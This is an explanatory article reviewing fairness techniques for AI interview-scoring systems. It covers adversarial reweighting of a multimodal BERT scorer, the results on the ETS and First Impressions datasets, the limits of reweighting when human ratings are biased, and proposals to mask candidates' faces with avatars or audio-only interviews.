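In *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, Hemamou and Coleman (2022) work with written applications and use the candidate's name instead of the face. They train the network to minimise the mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another) between the name and the representation of the CV. Fabris and colleagues report that this made gender and ethnicity harder to infer. It narrowed the gaps in results between men and women but not those between ethnic groups, which were smaller to begin with. A vendor could try the same approach on interview transcripts, since every employer knows its candidates' names.

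### Giving badly predicted candidates more weight

Putra and colleagues wanted a scorer that predicts ratings equally well for everyone. Their system starts with BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers. For every spoken word, software also supplies 88 measurements of the voice and 709 of the picture, including gaze, head position and facial movements. A component called a gate combines these into a shift, *H*, and adds it to the word's own list, *Z*:

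*new list* = *Z* + *α* × *H*, with *α* = min(*β* × |*Z*| / |*H*|, 1)

Here |*Z*| and |*H*| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows. Putra and colleagues set *β* to 1, so the voice and face can shift a word's arrow by no more than its own length.

BERT combines the results into one representation of the answer. A network called the learner predicts the rating from it, while an adversary sets each answer's weight:

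*weight of answer i* = 1 + *n* × *kᵢ* / (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *kₙ*)

where *n* is the number of answers in the batch and *kᵢ* is the adversary's output for answer *i*. The learner minimises the sum of the weighted errors, and the adversary maximises it. The adversary's goal is therefore the reverse of the learner's, but it never guesses anyone's group.

Suppose three answers in a batch each have a squared error of 0.01 and a fourth has 0.09. If the adversary's outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. Weighting raises the fourth answer's share of the total error from 75% to 89%, so the learner reduces the total most by predicting that answer better. No weight can fall below 1, and the average is always 2.

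The adversary is a small network, so it can't memorise individual mistakes and can raise the weights only of answers that have something in common. If the learner makes large errors on women with quiet voices, the adversary may raise the weights of their answers without a label for either trait. It may equally do this for people with poor microphones, and the developer can't tell from the weights alone which group it has found.

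Putra and colleagues describe the aim as Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. In this method, the worst-off are the people whose ratings the model predicts least accurately, who may not be the people with the lowest scores. If raters consistently mark down a group, the model may predict that group's ratings accurately, in which case the group gets no extra weight.

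### Results on the two datasets

Putra and colleagues tested the method on the ETS interviews and the First Impressions clips. They tried three versions, which measured the learner's error with squared error, cross-entropy (a measure designed for yes-or-no predictions) or both. The last three columns show differences between men and women, and the first two of these are in percentage points. "Suitable" means the human rating was above the cut-off.

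| Data and version | Correlation with ratings | Classified correctly | Gap in selection rate | Gap among suitable candidates | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, no reweighting | 0.43 | 58% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| ETS, squared error | 0.53 | 66% | 7.2 | 11.7 | 0.037 |
| ETS, cross-entropy | 0.59 | 53% | 8.0 | 13.7 | 0.197 |
| ETS, both | 0.48 | 63% | 1.2 | 6.3 | 0.019 |
| First Impressions, no reweighting | 0.23 | 49% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
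| First Impressions, squared error | 0.38 | 58% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.010 |
| First Impressions, cross-entropy | 0.40 | 66% | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.007 |
| First Impressions, both | 0.38 | 66% | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.004 |

The method is meant to reduce the gap in prediction error, and that gap shrank in five of the six comparisons with the original model. The gap among suitable candidates grew in all six, which Putra and colleagues acknowledge. They call this second measure equalized odds, but their formula is for equal opportunity.

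The original model's perfect fairness scores on the ETS interviews are probably meaningless, because its precision and recall match those of a model that puts every answer in the same class. Such a model selects everyone or nobody, so it selects men and women at the same rate. The reweighted versions look less fair partly because they distinguished between candidates.

On First Impressions, the improvement in selection rates is small enough that it could be due to chance. With 2,000 test clips, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2 points from chance alone, and the original gap was only 1.7 points. Among suitable candidates, the gap rose from 2.2 to 8.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

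It is also unclear how much of the better accuracy came from reweighting. Putra and colleagues stopped training the original model soon after it stopped improving, but they trained the reweighted versions for 200 full passes through the data and gave them a larger final network. To isolate the effect of the weights, they would have needed to train the same large network for just as long with every weight equal.

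The ETS gender labels add uncertainty because an image classifier assigned them using one to three frames of each video. The researchers used the labels only for testing.

### Words, voice and picture

Putra and colleagues also compared inputs on the ETS interviews, using the squared-error version.

| Inputs | Correlation with ratings | Average size of error (seven-point scale) | Classified correctly | Gap in selection rate | Gap among suitable candidates |
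|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.63 | 1.64 | 50% | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Words and voice | 0.41 | 1.71 | 62% | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Words and picture | 0.38 | 1.40 | 60% | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| All three | 0.53 | 0.83 | 66% | 7.2 | 11.7 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight. The correlations suggest that voice and picture do not make the scorer more accurate, although Putra and colleagues conclude that they make it more accurate but less fair. The model that used only words came closest to the raters' ordering of candidates, but its scores were at the wrong level, so many fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. A vendor can fix the level by multiplying every score by one constant and adding another, which leaves the order unchanged. After the best such adjustment, the error would be 0.78 standard deviations of the ratings for words alone and 0.85 for all three inputs.

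An employer that invites the top tenth of candidates needs them ranked correctly, so on this evidence it would do better with words alone. The adjustment would also change who passes the cut-off, so the gaps between men and women would need recalculating. All of these gaps are rough estimates because there were fewer than 400 test recordings.

### Why a better fit can reproduce the bias

Reweighting uses the human rating as the correct answer, but Jacques Junior and colleagues found bias in the First Impressions ratings, and Leong and colleagues suspected it in the ETS ratings. If raters scored a group unfairly low, a model that predicts their ratings for that group more accurately also reproduces the bias more accurately.

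Suppose an African-American speaker's clip merits 0.70, but the workers' preferences lower its rating to 0.60. A scorer that has seen few such clips may have learned only half of the deduction and predict 0.65. Its error against the rating is 0.05, so reweighting gives similar clips more weight and the prediction moves towards 0.60. This closes the accuracy gap between groups but moves the speaker's score further below the 0.70 the clip merits.

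Reweighting can help when the model itself adds a disadvantage. One of the rebuilt ChaLearn competition models gave African-American speakers lower interview scores than the workers had. Fitting the ratings better would raise those scores, but only to the workers' level.

The method also does not keep appearance out of the scorer's inputs. Of the 709 picture measurements, 380 describe the positions of points on the face or its overall shape. If face shape helps to predict a rating, the learner can use it, and the adversary does nothing to prevent this as long as the errors are small.

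A direct test would be to train both methods on scores with a known bias, like those in FairCVtest. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) takes this approach with written biographies, though its adversary needs gender labels. On interview data with a known bias, face decorrelation should bring the groups' scores closer together, while reweighting should bring each group's scores closer to the biased ratings.

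### Replacing the face in the recording

Both methods leave the ratings as they are. Masking or replacing the face before anyone rates the interview could keep appearance from affecting the ratings.

He, Deng and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*. They studied complaints about unfair hiring on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum, and found that job seekers' concerns extend to personal attributes that the law doesn't protect. One of their proposals is visual feature anonymization, which hides visual cues that can act as proxies. They present it as an untested idea for others to build and evaluate.

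An avatar that copies a candidate's movements could hide the face, skin colour, glasses, clothing and room all at once. Its expressions would still depend on how well the software tracks the real face, so a beard that hides part of a smile could lower the candidate's score. The voice would usually reveal the candidate's sex. Giving everyone the same avatar would pair some voices with a face that doesn't seem to fit, while letting candidates choose their avatar would create a new appearance cue.

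Raters would also need to see the avatars, because a scorer trained on ratings of the original recordings could still learn some of the raters' preference for good-looking candidates from voice or wording. To measure the benefit, a vendor could randomly assign raters to the original recordings or the avatar versions, then check whether good-looking candidates' advantage shrinks.

An audio interview hides the candidate's appearance more simply. In a field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to asynchronous audio interviews, asynchronous video interviews, live online interviews or a control group. Random assignment matters because applicants who choose audio may differ from those who choose video, for instance in how confident they feel on camera.
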